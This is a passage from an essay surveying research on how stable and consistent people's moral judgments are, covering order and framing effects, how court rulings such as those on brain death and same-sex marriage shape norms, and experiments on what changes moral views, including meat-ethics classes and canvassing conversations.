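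Participants split much more evenly, 53 to 47, over another pair of patients. One would gain 10 years, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years for a transplant. The other would gain 20 years and be able to work longer hours, but was obese, had no dependents and had waited three years. Individuals gave their own more frequent answer in 86 per cent of presentations. Accidental choices can't account for much of this inconsistency, because participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2 per cent of trials.

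These figures also show that people who disagree about the close pair are not just answering at random. Two answers from different people would differ about half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time at most for two answers from the same person. Most participants leaned toward one answer, but not strongly enough to give it every time.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions, each of which included the same six pairs twice. On average, participants departed from their own more frequent answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would do so about 34 to 38 per cent of the time, rather than 50 per cent, because the more frequent answer is only identified afterwards.

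Answers were least stable when the choice was close by the participant's own standards. Keswani and colleagues estimated these standards from each person's choices on other pairs. If β is the weight a person gives to a feature F, such as years of life gained, then the pull towards patient A over patient B is:

pull towards A = sum over all features of β × (A's value − B's value)

When the pull is near zero, the considerations roughly cancel out, so a small disturbance, such as noticing one feature before another, could change the answer. People who considered more features were also less consistent, as were those who took longer to decide. A person who weighs everything carefully may well give less repeatable answers than one who looks only at years of life gained, but that does not necessarily make their judgment worse.

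Keswani and colleagues also looked for lasting changes in how people decided. Over the sessions, some participants came to rely on fewer features. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired of the kidney cases. Others kept using many features but weighted them quite differently from one session to the next. Researchers can't tell learning from fatigue using records of choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

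Allocating a kidney was presumably unfamiliar to most participants, yet their answers on the easy pairs were nearly identical from session to session. Unfamiliarity alone evidently doesn't make a judgment unstable, at least when all the considerations favor the same answer. The case of the patient on the ventilator was harder because the considerations conflicted.

### Verdicts that depend on what came first

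Repeating a question exactly can't show whether judgments depend on things that should make no difference, such as which of two cases comes first. Other experiments vary these things. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether order influences professional philosophers less than other people. They found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups. The order in which philosophers had seen the cases also affected their views on general moral principles.

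The philosophers may have answered too quickly, or the cases may have been outside their specialities. To address these possible objections, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects for *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. Half of each group were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Participants judged a case in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five, and another in which someone pushes or drops a person into the boxcar's path.

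Participants rated each act on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Diverting the boxcar scored 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, while pushing scored 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. The order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the two acts: 24 per cent of participants gave them the same rating when diverting came first, compared with 45 per cent when pushing came first.

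Philosophers were about as susceptible as everyone else. Reflection roughly doubled the time people took but did not reduce the effect. The effect was not detectably smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these cases, or among those who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. The share of ethics professors who rated the two acts the same rose from 26 to 56 per cent when the order changed. This shift was bigger than among the other philosophers, although the difference between the groups could be due to chance. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the order effects in philosophers.

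The evidence on principles is weaker. The earlier study found that order affected how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect of saving others. The later study detected no such effect, with 59 per cent of philosophers endorsing the doctrine after one order and 62 per cent after the other.

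Careful reasoning can produce order effects. A person who has just condemned pushing a man to his death may notice that diverting the boxcar also kills one to save five, and judge it more harshly to be consistent. Campbell and Kumar describe this kind of comparison between like cases, and each step of it is reasonable. But someone who starts with the boxcar case can reason just as carefully and reach a different view. This fits Armstrong's concession that conclusions about a new case may depend on which analogies people think of first.

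### How many verdicts survive a change of wording

The best-known framing effect comes from a problem devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and one programme would certainly save 200 of them. The alternative has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the problem was worded this way, 72 per cent of people chose the certain programme. When another group read that 400 people would die under that programme, only 22 per cent chose it, although the outcome is the same.

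Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave participants similar problems. When the first problem they saw described deaths, 79 per cent of philosophers took the gamble, compared with 32 per cent when it described lives saved. Some people may not have read the two descriptions as equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" that at least 400 will, which would make the gamble more attractive in the version about deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, partly because the effect was no smaller among experts who knew the classic problem and presumably understood that the numbers were exact.

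The average framing effect on moral judgments is smaller than the one in this famous example. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive descriptions, such as lives saved, with negative ones, such as lives lost. In experiments that gave each description to a different group, the average effect was d = 0.50, meaning the groups' averages differed by half a standard deviation. The estimate fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias, which arises because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.22 would place the average member of one group at about the 59th percentile of the other.

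According to McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), Demaree-Cotton (2014) concluded in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that moral intuitions are fairly reliable, because about 80 per cent of those subject to framing effects don't change with the frame. May similarly argues that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and in small ways. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald and colleagues dispute May's estimates and argue that framing would be a problem even if they were right.

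The figure of 80 per cent comes from mistaking the net change in approval for the share of people who would change their verdict. Suppose two otherwise similar groups of 100 people read different descriptions of the same act, and 60 people approve in the first group and 40 in the second. The 20-point gap could arise because 20 people would switch from approval to disapproval. It could also arise because all 60 approvers would switch to disapproval and all 40 disapprovers would switch to approval. The share of people who would give the same verdict under both descriptions could therefore be anywhere from zero to 80 per cent.

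A share of zero is hardly plausible, but measuring the actual share requires a study that shows both descriptions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this argument in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and report such a study of four types of framing effect. However, participants who recognise the second description may repeat their first answer to look consistent. Even people who keep their verdict may hold it more or less strongly depending on the description, and *Reliable but not home free?* argues that this alone is a problem for philosophers who rely on intuitions.

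That 2016 paper argues that when a person barely approves of something under one description and firmly approves of it under another, the verdict is the same but the weight it should carry against other considerations has changed.

The method of asking can also reverse which of two acts in a sacrificial dilemma people judge more moral, even when the methods should be equivalent. Landy, Lemli and colleagues found this in six studies with 719 participants, reported in *Moral preference reversals*. Influences from outside the question seem weaker. McDonald and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which things like bad smells affected moral judgments less than many psychologists had claimed. The Experimental Philosophy Blog goes further and argues that the supposed effects of dirty desks or hot coffee are not real, and that framing effects should no longer be grouped with them.

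Even a sound estimate of how many judgments survive rewording might not apply to new cases. McDonald and colleagues included only experiments whose two descriptions had the same expected outcome, and anyone can check that saving 200 people out of 600 means 400 die. No similar check could show whether "a patient whose brain has stopped working" and "a corpse whose heart is still beating" describe the same thing, because that was what doctors had to decide. Choosing one of those descriptions partly decides the question, so people's resistance to rewording in the disease problem is weak evidence of how well they would resist it in a case like this.

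### Imagined cases and real ones

A person might give the same verdict each time, however the case is worded, and still act differently in real life. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report the objection that participants don't take laboratory dilemmas seriously enough to respond as they would in life. If so, careless answers may explain some of the instability in their study, and people's real judgments may be steadier. The kidney experiments have a similar limitation because they asked members of the public about imaginary patients. Keswani and colleagues note that medical professionals might decide differently.

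Real behaviour would not settle the matter by itself, though. Someone who says that the man on the footbridge should be pushed, and then fails to push him, may have discovered that they think it wrong. They may also have been frightened, or doubted that his weight would stop the car, which is certain in the dilemma but could not be for a real bystander. We therefore also need to consider what the person says afterwards. If they regret not pushing him, they still hold their original judgment.

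In vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to the womb, shows how a whole society can face the same gap between imagining a case and living with it. Until the first birth in 1978, anyone who judged the procedure had to imagine the children it would produce. Comparing polls from before and after that date might not show whether people had foreseen their own views. Even if most people opposed the procedure in the early polls and most accepted it twenty years later, the first group had not necessarily misjudged their own values.

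That conclusion would be premature, because people's beliefs about the facts may have changed while their values stayed the same, as with coughing in public. Someone who feared that the children would be ill could accept the procedure once healthy children were born. If each poll used a new sample, part of the shift could also have come from younger generations replacing older ones.

Pollsters also usually ask people whether a practice is wrong, not whether they would still think it wrong if the children were healthy. To answer the second question, people have to predict their own response to the facts. To test those predictions, a researcher would have to ask the same people both questions before a technology arrived and go back to them afterwards. People who correctly predicted that healthy children would change their minds would have forecast their values well, even though they reversed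 their verdict.

In Armstrong's terms, participants in the laboratory studies have to weigh concepts, but they hardly ever have to notice that their concepts don't fit or work out which new ones they need. More realistic staging would not change this. A runaway boxcar is unusual, but death, rescue and killing are familiar ideas, and the story says exactly who will live and who will die under each option. The kidney pairs are presented as lists of features that the experimenters have already judged relevant. Armstrong's semi-sentient teddy bears would make participants both notice the poor fit and work out new concepts. Putting a case like that to the same people several times, with a pet as the first comparison for some and a servant for others, would test extrapolation more directly than another boxcar study.

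## How courts and other institutions settle new moral cases

Courts might help the owner of one of Armstrong's semi-sentient teddy bears decide how to treat it. If the company sold enough of them, somebody would eventually sue over a neglected teddy, and a judge would have to decide whether it was merely property. Most people would hear of the decision without having thought the question through, and many would take it for granted when the next strange product appeared.

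Some participants in online debates about how to give AI systems human values argue that people generally extend their values to new cases through institutions. In their view, a court or other institution rules on an unclear case, people adjust their norms to the ruling, and the adjusted norms are the starting point for the next unclear case. They think individuals can't apply a fixed set of values to situations far from their experience, although people feel as if they can.

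### Who does the extrapolating

A series of court rulings can lead people to accept a practice they would have rejected at first. Suppose people accept a new practice only if it differs in at most two respects from one they already accept. A court approves such a practice, and people get used to it. After five such rulings, they may accept a practice that differs in ten respects from anything they originally accepted.

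Supporters of this institutional account compare it with music. Musicians use a general sense of what sounds good to make music near the limit of what listeners will recognise. Listeners get used to it, and the next musicians start from there. But the comparison also gives some support to the opposing view, because if a general sense of quality works at all beyond familiar music, then individuals do extrapolate, though perhaps not very far.

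Critics reply that people still supply the judgments at every step. The judge in the teddy bear case is a person with no earlier teddy bear ruling to follow. Critics add that their argument doesn't require individuals to extrapolate without limit, since both sides accept that people revise their views a little at a time. If those revisions follow a consistent pattern, the pattern is a fact about people, and a good enough observer might predict where it leads without waiting for the rulings.

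Defenders answer that a society's value judgments exist separately from any individual and could continue even if the individuals changed greatly. A language is much the same, since no single speaker decides what English words mean, but speakers still produce every sentence. So even if shared values exist separately from individuals, that doesn't show that individuals contribute little to them.

The two sides still disagree about whether the route people take to a conclusion matters. On an intermediate view, the answer to how people's values should extend should come only from them, but facts about isolated individuals don't determine it, because the same people could reach different conclusions by different routes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's finding that the order of cases affects people's judgments gives this view some support. If a court happened to hear one case before another, its ruling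 would set a precedent, and the order could then influence decisions for decades.

### From an unclear case to a new baseline

Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares judges with AI systems and begins with a simplified picture of how a judge decides. Together with an account of how the public responds, it gives a process with five steps:

1. A case arises that the existing rules don't clearly cover.
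2. The judge looks for a pattern in earlier decisions and extends it to the case.
3. The court publishes its decision and its reasons.
4. People change their expectations of what others will accept and what officials will enforce.
5. The decision becomes a precedent, and the next unclear case starts from there.

In the second step, a judge faces the same difficulty as a child learning a rule from examples, because several rules may fit every earlier decision. Caputo cites *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, an English case that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used to show this. Mrs McLoughlin was at home when a road accident killed one of her children and injured her husband and other children. She learned of it about two hours later, saw her family in hospital, and sued the responsible drivers for the psychiatric harm she suffered. Most earlier claimants who won had been at the scene or arrived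 very soon afterwards. Those decisions fitted a rule that only people at or near the scene could claim, but also a rule that anyone could claim if the driver should have foreseen their suffering.

Caputo explains that when precedent supports more than one rule, judges choose between them by considering values such as justice, fairness and policy. The more a new case differs from the old ones, the more these values matter. In 1982 the House of Lords decided for Mrs McLoughlin, but the judges gave different reasons, and the limits of the new rule remained unclear. In 1989 a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium eventually killed 97 people. Relatives who had watched the disaster on television or identified bodies hours later also sued, but the House of Lords rejected their claims. Claimants now had to show a close tie of affection to a victim and closeness to the event in time and place.

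Repeated application thus made the rule's meaning more complete, as Caputo says it generally does. It would have been hard to write those limits into the rule beforehand. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, whom Caputo quotes, said people cannot fully regulate the future because they don't know what facts it will bring and haven't settled exactly what they want. A legislator who had never imagined relatives watching a disaster live on television would have had no view about whether they should be able to claim.

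Someone comparing cases privately can drop an earlier verdict they regret, whereas a judge in a system of precedent must sometimes follow decisions they disagree with. Following precedent makes the law more predictable, but it can also preserve a mistake.

In *Alignment is social*, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield describes the fourth step. Her definition of "institution" includes even a discussion among colleagues about whether it was all right to leave the milk out, provided such discussions follow a predictable pattern. Small groups can settle most questions this way. As groups grow, take in newcomers and try new things, they disagree more about what is acceptable and come to rely on elders, chiefs or courts to decide.

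Hadfield argues that an elder or a supreme court has authority because everyone knows that everyone else will look to it when deciding what to punish. A ruling could therefore change behaviour quickly by changing what people expect of one another, even if it persuaded no one that it was right. Hadfield adds that people in successful groups must be able to count on their work still being acceptable tomorrow, but the group must also be able to change its rules when circumstances change.

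### Brain death since 1968

The case of the patient on the ventilator went through all five steps, although the first body to rule on it was not a court. French neurologists described patients in this condition in 1959. The question became more urgent when Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant, in Cape Town in December 1967, because a heart is far more useful for transplant if it has not stopped for long.

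In 1968, Harvard Medical School set up a committee, chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, made up mostly of doctors but also including a lawyer, a theologian and a historian. That August, its report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, proposed a new criterion for death. The criterion required doctors to confirm that the patient was completely unresponsive, with no movement, breathing or reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would serve as supporting evidence. Doctors also had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out low body temperature and sedative drugs as causes.

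The committee gave two reasons for the change. Keeping such patients on ventilators burdened families, hospitals and others who needed the beds, and the old criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. Neither reason shows that the patients were dead. The best-known justification for the ruling on brain death came more than a decade later, in 1981, when a US presidential commission argued more fully that the brain coordinates the body's organs, so that without it there is no longer an organism functioning as a whole.

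The committee also advised doctors to declare the patient dead before switching off the ventilator. Otherwise, under the law at the time, the patient would still have been legally alive when they switched it off. The doctor's action would be the same either way, but the declaration changed which existing rule applied.

The committee had no legal power and thought no new statute was necessary, because the law already left doctors to determine when somebody had died. Legislators and courts took up the question anyway. Kansas passed the first American statute recognising brain death in 1970. In May 1968, surgeons in Virginia had transplanted the heart of Bruce Tucker, a labourer, without his family's permission, and his brother sued them. The judge let the jury consider the loss of brain function in deciding when Tucker had died, and in 1972 the jury found for the surgeons. In 1977 the highest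 court in Massachusetts upheld the murder conviction of a man whose victim had been on a ventilator. The court rejected the argument that doctors had caused the death by removing the ventilator, because the victim was already dead when they did so.

Most American states have adopted some form of the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law from the start of the 1980s. Under the act, a person is dead if their circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if all functions of their entire brain have. Doctors must determine death by accepted medical standards.

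In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court had to decide whether doctors could withdraw treatment from Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman who was permanently unconscious and on a ventilator. Parts of her brain still worked, so she was alive by the Harvard criteria. The court allowed her father to have the ventilator removed. Defining brain death had made it easier to consider whether treatment should continue separately from whether the patient had died.

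Public opinion has only partly come to match the law on brain death. Siminoff, Burant and Youngner (2004) surveyed 1,351 Ohio residents. Almost all had heard of brain death, but only about a third believed that a brain-dead person was legally dead. When the survey described a brain-dead patient, 86 per cent classed the patient as dead. But 57 per cent also classed a patient in a coma as dead, though the law counts such a patient as alive. Hospitals can evidently follow a settled rule for decades while many of the people it applies to misunderstand it.

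The model law requires the loss of all brain functions, yet in some patients who meet the usual tests, the hypothalamus, a part of the brain, still helps to regulate hormones. Critics conclude that doctors declare some people dead who do not meet the legal definition. Defenders reply that these functions don't matter to whether the person is alive. That position is reasonable, but the text of the law makes no such exception. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted the model law, began work on a revision in 2021 and paused it in 2023 because the participants could not agree.

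Some families reject brain death as a criterion for death, and New Jersey has allowed a religious exemption since 1991. In December 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead after complications from surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where she remained on a ventilator until 2018. California had issued a death certificate in 2013, and New Jersey issued another when her heart stopped, so for more than four years she was legally dead in California but alive in New Jersey.

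In Japan, by contrast, a heart transplant in 1968 led to a criminal investigation and lasting public distrust. Japan did not pass a law allowing surgeons to take organs from brain-dead donors until 1997, and the law at first required the donor's prior written consent. This is weak evidence that early decisions and events influence how a society settles a moral question, since Japan and the United States differ in many other ways that could affect how people think about death.

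### Whether people's attitudes follow a ruling

We can't tell from the brain death case how much the rulings changed people's minds, because doctors, families and judges were all responding to the same machines. Same-sex marriage in the United States is a better test, because researchers had measured opinions on it for years, different states legalised it at different times, and the Supreme Court extended it to the whole country on 26 June 2015.

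For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes* (2017), the psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck ran an experiment before the ruling that varied how likely a decision in favour of same-sex marriage appeared. Participants who read that it was likely thought other Americans were more supportive, and they also expressed more favourable attitudes themselves. Tankard and Paluck then surveyed 1,063 people in five rounds before and after the real decision. After it, participants thought more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes did not change. A separate data set, which compared different people before and after the ruling, showed the same pattern.

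Hadfield's account predicts something close to this, since a public ruling changed people's expectations of one another before it changed their private views. The result also fits van de Poel's example of a practice that depends on what people believe others approve of. However, the rounds of questions covered only a short period, and attitudes might have changed later.

In *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (2019), Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues covered a much longer period, analysing about a million responses over twelve years from volunteers who took tests on a public website. The tests measured explicit bias by asking people how they felt about gay and straight people, and implicit bias by timing how quickly they paired gay or straight people with good or bad words in a sorting task. Both kinds of bias were already falling before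 states legalised same-sex marriage, and fell faster afterwards.

By contrast, in the 15 states that never legalised same-sex marriage themselves, bias increased after the Supreme Court's decision forced them to accept it. Residents may have taken a decision by their own state as a sign of their neighbours' views, but seen one from Washington as an imposition. These 15 states were already different from the others, so the source of the ruling may not fully explain the result.

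The two studies conflict on whether personal attitudes changed, but they measured different things. Tankard and Paluck questioned the same people shortly before and after one national ruling. Ofosu and colleagues compared different volunteers over many years, mostly around state decisions. If attitudes improved in some states and worsened in others after June 2015, the national average might barely change, and both results would be correct. Testing this possibility properly would require a panel large enough to follow residents of both groups of states for several years.

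Each design also has a weakness that the other largely avoids. The website's volunteers chose to take the tests, and the mix of people who did so may have changed over time. A panel is better at ruling out such changes, but people may repeat their earlier answers to seem consistent. States also tend to legalise same-sex marriage when opinion is already moving. Suppose bias in a state falls by 1 point a year before legalisation and 2 points a year afterwards. After three years, bias is 3 points lower than it would have been on the old trend, but the law caused that difference only if the decline would not have sped up anyway. The evidence that a ruling changes perceived norms is fairly good, but the evidence that it changes adults' own attitudes is mixed.

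### Backlash, capture and premature rulings

A ruling can harden opposition instead of creating a new norm. The increase in bias in the 15 states looks like a backlash, but in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2016), Bishin, Hayes and colleagues used online experiments and a natural experiment and found no sign that advances in gay rights turned opinion against gay people. Backlash in average opinion is probably less common than political commentary suggests, though a small group that becomes angrier and better organised could matter a good deal without moving the average.

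People can also divide after a ruling. The US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. In *Republican Schoolmaster* (1989), Franklin and Kosaki compared surveys from before and after the decision. Apparently as a result of the ruling, support for abortion to protect a woman's health rose, but social groups moved further apart on abortion for other reasons.

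Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who supported abortion rights and later joined the Supreme Court, argued in a 1992 lecture that *Roe* had gone too far too quickly. She thought a narrower decision, striking down only the extreme Texas law before the court, would have let state legislatures continue their reforms. The legal writers Linda Greenhouse and Reva Siegel have challenged the history behind this view, pointing out that political conflict over abortion was growing before the court ruled. *Roe* had still not become a baseline that both sides accepted when the court overturned it in 2022, almost fifty years after the decision. Caputo notes that the majority treated following precedent as a norm with exceptions, while the dissenting judges accused it of abandoning the principle.

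The post *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI* proposes law as a guide to human values. One commenter cites reproductive rights to argue that law expresses those values only partially. Another participant replies that democratic law is imperfect but that no better synthesis of people's values exists. Both points can be true, but the second depends on the people whose values matter having had some say in the decision, which isn't always the case.

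In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution whom officials had classed as "feeble-minded". Her lawyer, a former board member of that institution and a friend of the people who wanted the operation, barely contested their evidence. One side therefore controlled both arguments in what looked like a fair test of the law.

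The court also reasoned by analogy. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover sterilisation. He treated the cases as alike because both burdened an individual for the public good. He did not address the difference between the penalty for refusing vaccination in the earlier case, a five-dollar fine, and an operation that took away a woman's ability to have children. Other states then passed or enforced similar laws, and American officials sterilised more than 60,000 people over the century.

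Many people came to see *Buck v. Bell*, which upheld forced sterilisation, as wrong. That would be hard to explain if people only adjusted their norms to rulings. In 1942 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that allowed the state to sterilise repeat thieves but exempted embezzlers, because the judges saw no difference between the two crimes that justified such unequal treatment. The court did not overturn *Buck v. Bell* in that case and has never formally done so.

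## What makes a person change a moral view

Many people came to condemn forced sterilisation while *Buck v. Bell* still stood. Some were too young to have held an earlier view, but others must have changed their minds, and the court's ruling can't explain why. Researchers have tested possible causes, including arguments, cases that conflict with a principle and conversations with strangers. They need a comparison group because people's verdicts vary from week to week even when nothing is done to change them. They also need to question the same people again later, since a change that disappears by the following month isn't individual updating.

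### Arguments about eating meat

The most thorough test of the effect of argument is *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, by the philosophers Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020). They divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of farmed animals, and discussed it for 50 minutes. The other did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer expected the first group to buy less meat afterwards, but Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference. In his earlier research, philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong, but said they ate it about as often.

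About a week later, 43 per cent of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. They focused mainly on purchases of at least $4.99, which left out most small snacks and drinks.

In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) report repeating their experiment with 730 students. This time everyone discussed the article by Rachels, and about half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating meat from such farms is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent. The receipts came from 113 of these students and from 226 others who had not taken the classes.

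| Group | Purchases of $4.99 or more with meat, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, discussed charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2017, discussed meat | 52% | 45% |
| 2019, not in the classes | 52% | 53% |
| 2019, discussed meat and saw the film | 51% | 37% |
| 2019, discussed meat without the film | 50% | 47% |

The fall in the last row could easily be due to chance, although the same students' purchases of all sizes showed a slightly clearer decline, from 30 to 25 per cent. Few students, if any, became vegetarians. In the first experiment, only two students had receipts that clearly showed a vegetarian diet, and one of them had bought no meat beforehand either. Most of the decline came from many students eating somewhat less meat.

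Another measure showed no effect. In the first experiment, the researchers gave students $10 vouchers for a restaurant with several vegan dishes. In each group, 10 per cent of those who used the vouchers chose a meal without meat. Only a third of students used them, so this test could have missed a modest effect. The correlation between agreeing that factory-farmed meat is unethical and buying meat was also weak, at −0.13. Some students may have bought less meat without changing their moral view, or changed their view without buying less.

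Arguments can also fail or backfire. Students who had read Singer's case against spending on luxuries were slightly less inclined to say they would avoid such spending than students who had read about meat. Those who read Singer may have resented the challenge, or realised from the article how much they would have to give up.

It is hard to tell which part of the lesson worked. In the first experiment, all the assistants who taught the meat sessions were vegetarians. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel thought social influence from them and from classmates probably mattered most, the film less, and rational argument least, while Cokelet and Singer gave reason a bigger role. The second experiment counts somewhat against Schwitzgebel's guess, because purchases fell by similar amounts whether or not the assistant was a vegetarian, and opinions shifted as much without the film as with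 it. Classmates may still have influenced one another. When students could pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for a day, the share who pledged ranged from 5 per cent in one session to 79 per cent in another.

In the first experiment, the reduction lasted at least several weeks with no sign of fading. The researchers had hoped to follow the second group for a year or more, but the pandemic closed the restaurants. In a similar experiment, the economists Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Bustamante gave students in some economics classes a talk on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of eating less of it, and tracked 215 students' meals for a year. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say that meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of purchases, and that this drop had roughly disappeared by the end of the year. But the economists' abstract, which appears in The Vegan Society's *Eating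 to Save the Planet*, reports a weaker but still statistically significant effect through the full academic year.

In a later analysis of more than 100,000 meals over three years, the economists found that students who had heard the talk reduced their meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of reversal. This is good evidence that one lesson can change a habit for years, but weaker evidence of moral change, because a student worried about heart disease could give up beef without thinking that eating it is wrong.

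### A single case against a principle

People can often dismiss someone else's argument, but they may find it harder to dismiss a conflict between two of their own beliefs. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) looked for such a conflict in the principle that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people strongly agree with this principle, yet almost everyone also thinks it is wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and give the organs to five others.

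In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories online. For one group the last story was about the surgeon, and for the other it had no moral content. Everyone then rated the principle by moving a marker along an unnumbered line, which made it hard to remember and repeat the rating later. Those who had just judged the surgeon rated the principle 0.79 standard deviations lower than the other group did. When 67 participants returned about six hours later, the difference was still 0.59.

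The second experiment added people who rated the principle only in the later session. If nobody had revised their view, then about half the time a randomly chosen member of the comparison group would have rated the principle higher than a randomly chosen person who had read about the surgeon. In the later session, the actual figure was 80 per cent among people who had also rated the principle earlier and 67 per cent among those who had not. Horne and colleagues conclude that people revise their beliefs without anyone prompting them. Giving a rating immediately may have strengthened the effect, though the difference between the two figures could also be due to chance.

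The explanation by coherence is that a person who notices two incompatible beliefs lowers their confidence in at least one of them, usually the one they held less firmly. Suppose someone is 70 per cent sure of the principle and 95 per cent sure that the surgeon must not kill the patient, and has never compared the two. If the two beliefs had seemed unrelated until then, ruling out the possibility that both are true gives:

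confidence in the principle = (0.70 × 0.05) / (1 − 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.10

confidence in the verdict = (0.95 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.85

The principle loses 60 points and the verdict only 10. If the starting figures were reversed, the person would keep the principle and come to accept the killing. The numbers are invented, and people surely don't calculate this way, but the example shows why one case can weaken a general principle so much. People also use this kind of consistency reasoning to judge new cases.

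The experiment has two main weaknesses besides the short follow-up. Roughly two-thirds of the participants did not come back, although their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the participants who did. It is also uncertain whether anyone changed a value. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that people can read "whatever means necessary" in a weaker sense, without thinking of killing an innocent person. Someone who first read the words that way, and then thought of the surgeon, may only have noticed what the principle implied. People with a strong conviction, especially one they have stated in public, may also avoid the conflict by denying that their principle applies to the case.

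### Conversations with strangers

Some campaigners try to change people's views by asking them about their own lives. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested this in South Florida. Miami-Dade County had passed an ordinance in December 2014 protecting transgender people from discrimination, and local campaigners feared a backlash. In June 2015, 56 canvassers spoke with 501 voters, according to PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice study says*.

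In a study by Broockman and Kalla, canvassers talked to some voters about transgender people and to others about recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, which took about ten minutes, they asked voters to describe a time when someone had judged them for being different, and then to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences. The voters had earlier joined what looked like an unrelated online survey, so the researchers could question them again after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months without revealing the connection. Voters who had talked about transgender people were less prejudiced than the others, and still were after three months.

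Michael LaCour and Donald Green had earlier reported even more impressive effects from doorstep conversations about same-sex marriage, but the journal *Science* retracted their study in May 2015 after Broockman, Kalla and another researcher found irregularities in the data. The Florida experiment tested the same method on a different topic and with different voters, so it can't confirm the retracted result, but it does show that a brief conversation can have an effect that lasts for months.

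Broockman and Kalla then tested which part of the conversation mattered. In three further experiments, 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. In the first, on unauthorised immigrants, arguments alone had no effect on voters' attitudes, but adding a nonjudgmental exchange of personal stories to the same conversations reduced hostility for at least four months. The other two experiments found similar effects on attitudes to transgender people. The average effect was only 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a typical voter from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile.

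Arguments may have worked in the classroom but failed at voters' doors because the students had a required reading and almost an hour to discuss it, and many had probably given little thought to the ethics of eating meat. Voters had heard arguments about immigration for years and knew which side they were on. Someone who listens without condemning them gives them less reason to defend that side. But feeling warmer towards a group is different from thinking it is owed more, so some of the change may have been in feeling only.

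### How a preference becomes a moral issue

A person can also come to see a moral question where they used to see only a matter of taste. The psychologist Paul Rozin called this moralisation. Somebody who dislikes aubergines doesn't care if other people eat them, but a person who gives up meat on moral grounds may well object when others eat it. Many Americans likewise came to see smoking, once an ordinary habit, as something a considerate person would not do near a child.

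*Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (Rozin, Markwith and Stoess, 1997) compared people who avoided meat for moral reasons with people who avoided it for their health. The moral vegetarians gave more reasons for their diet and found meat more disgusting. Disgust might help turn a preference into a value by making a lapse feel repulsive rather than just unwise. It might equally develop after someone has decided that eating meat is wrong. Because the study compared people who were already vegetarians, it can't show whether the disgust or the moral view came first.

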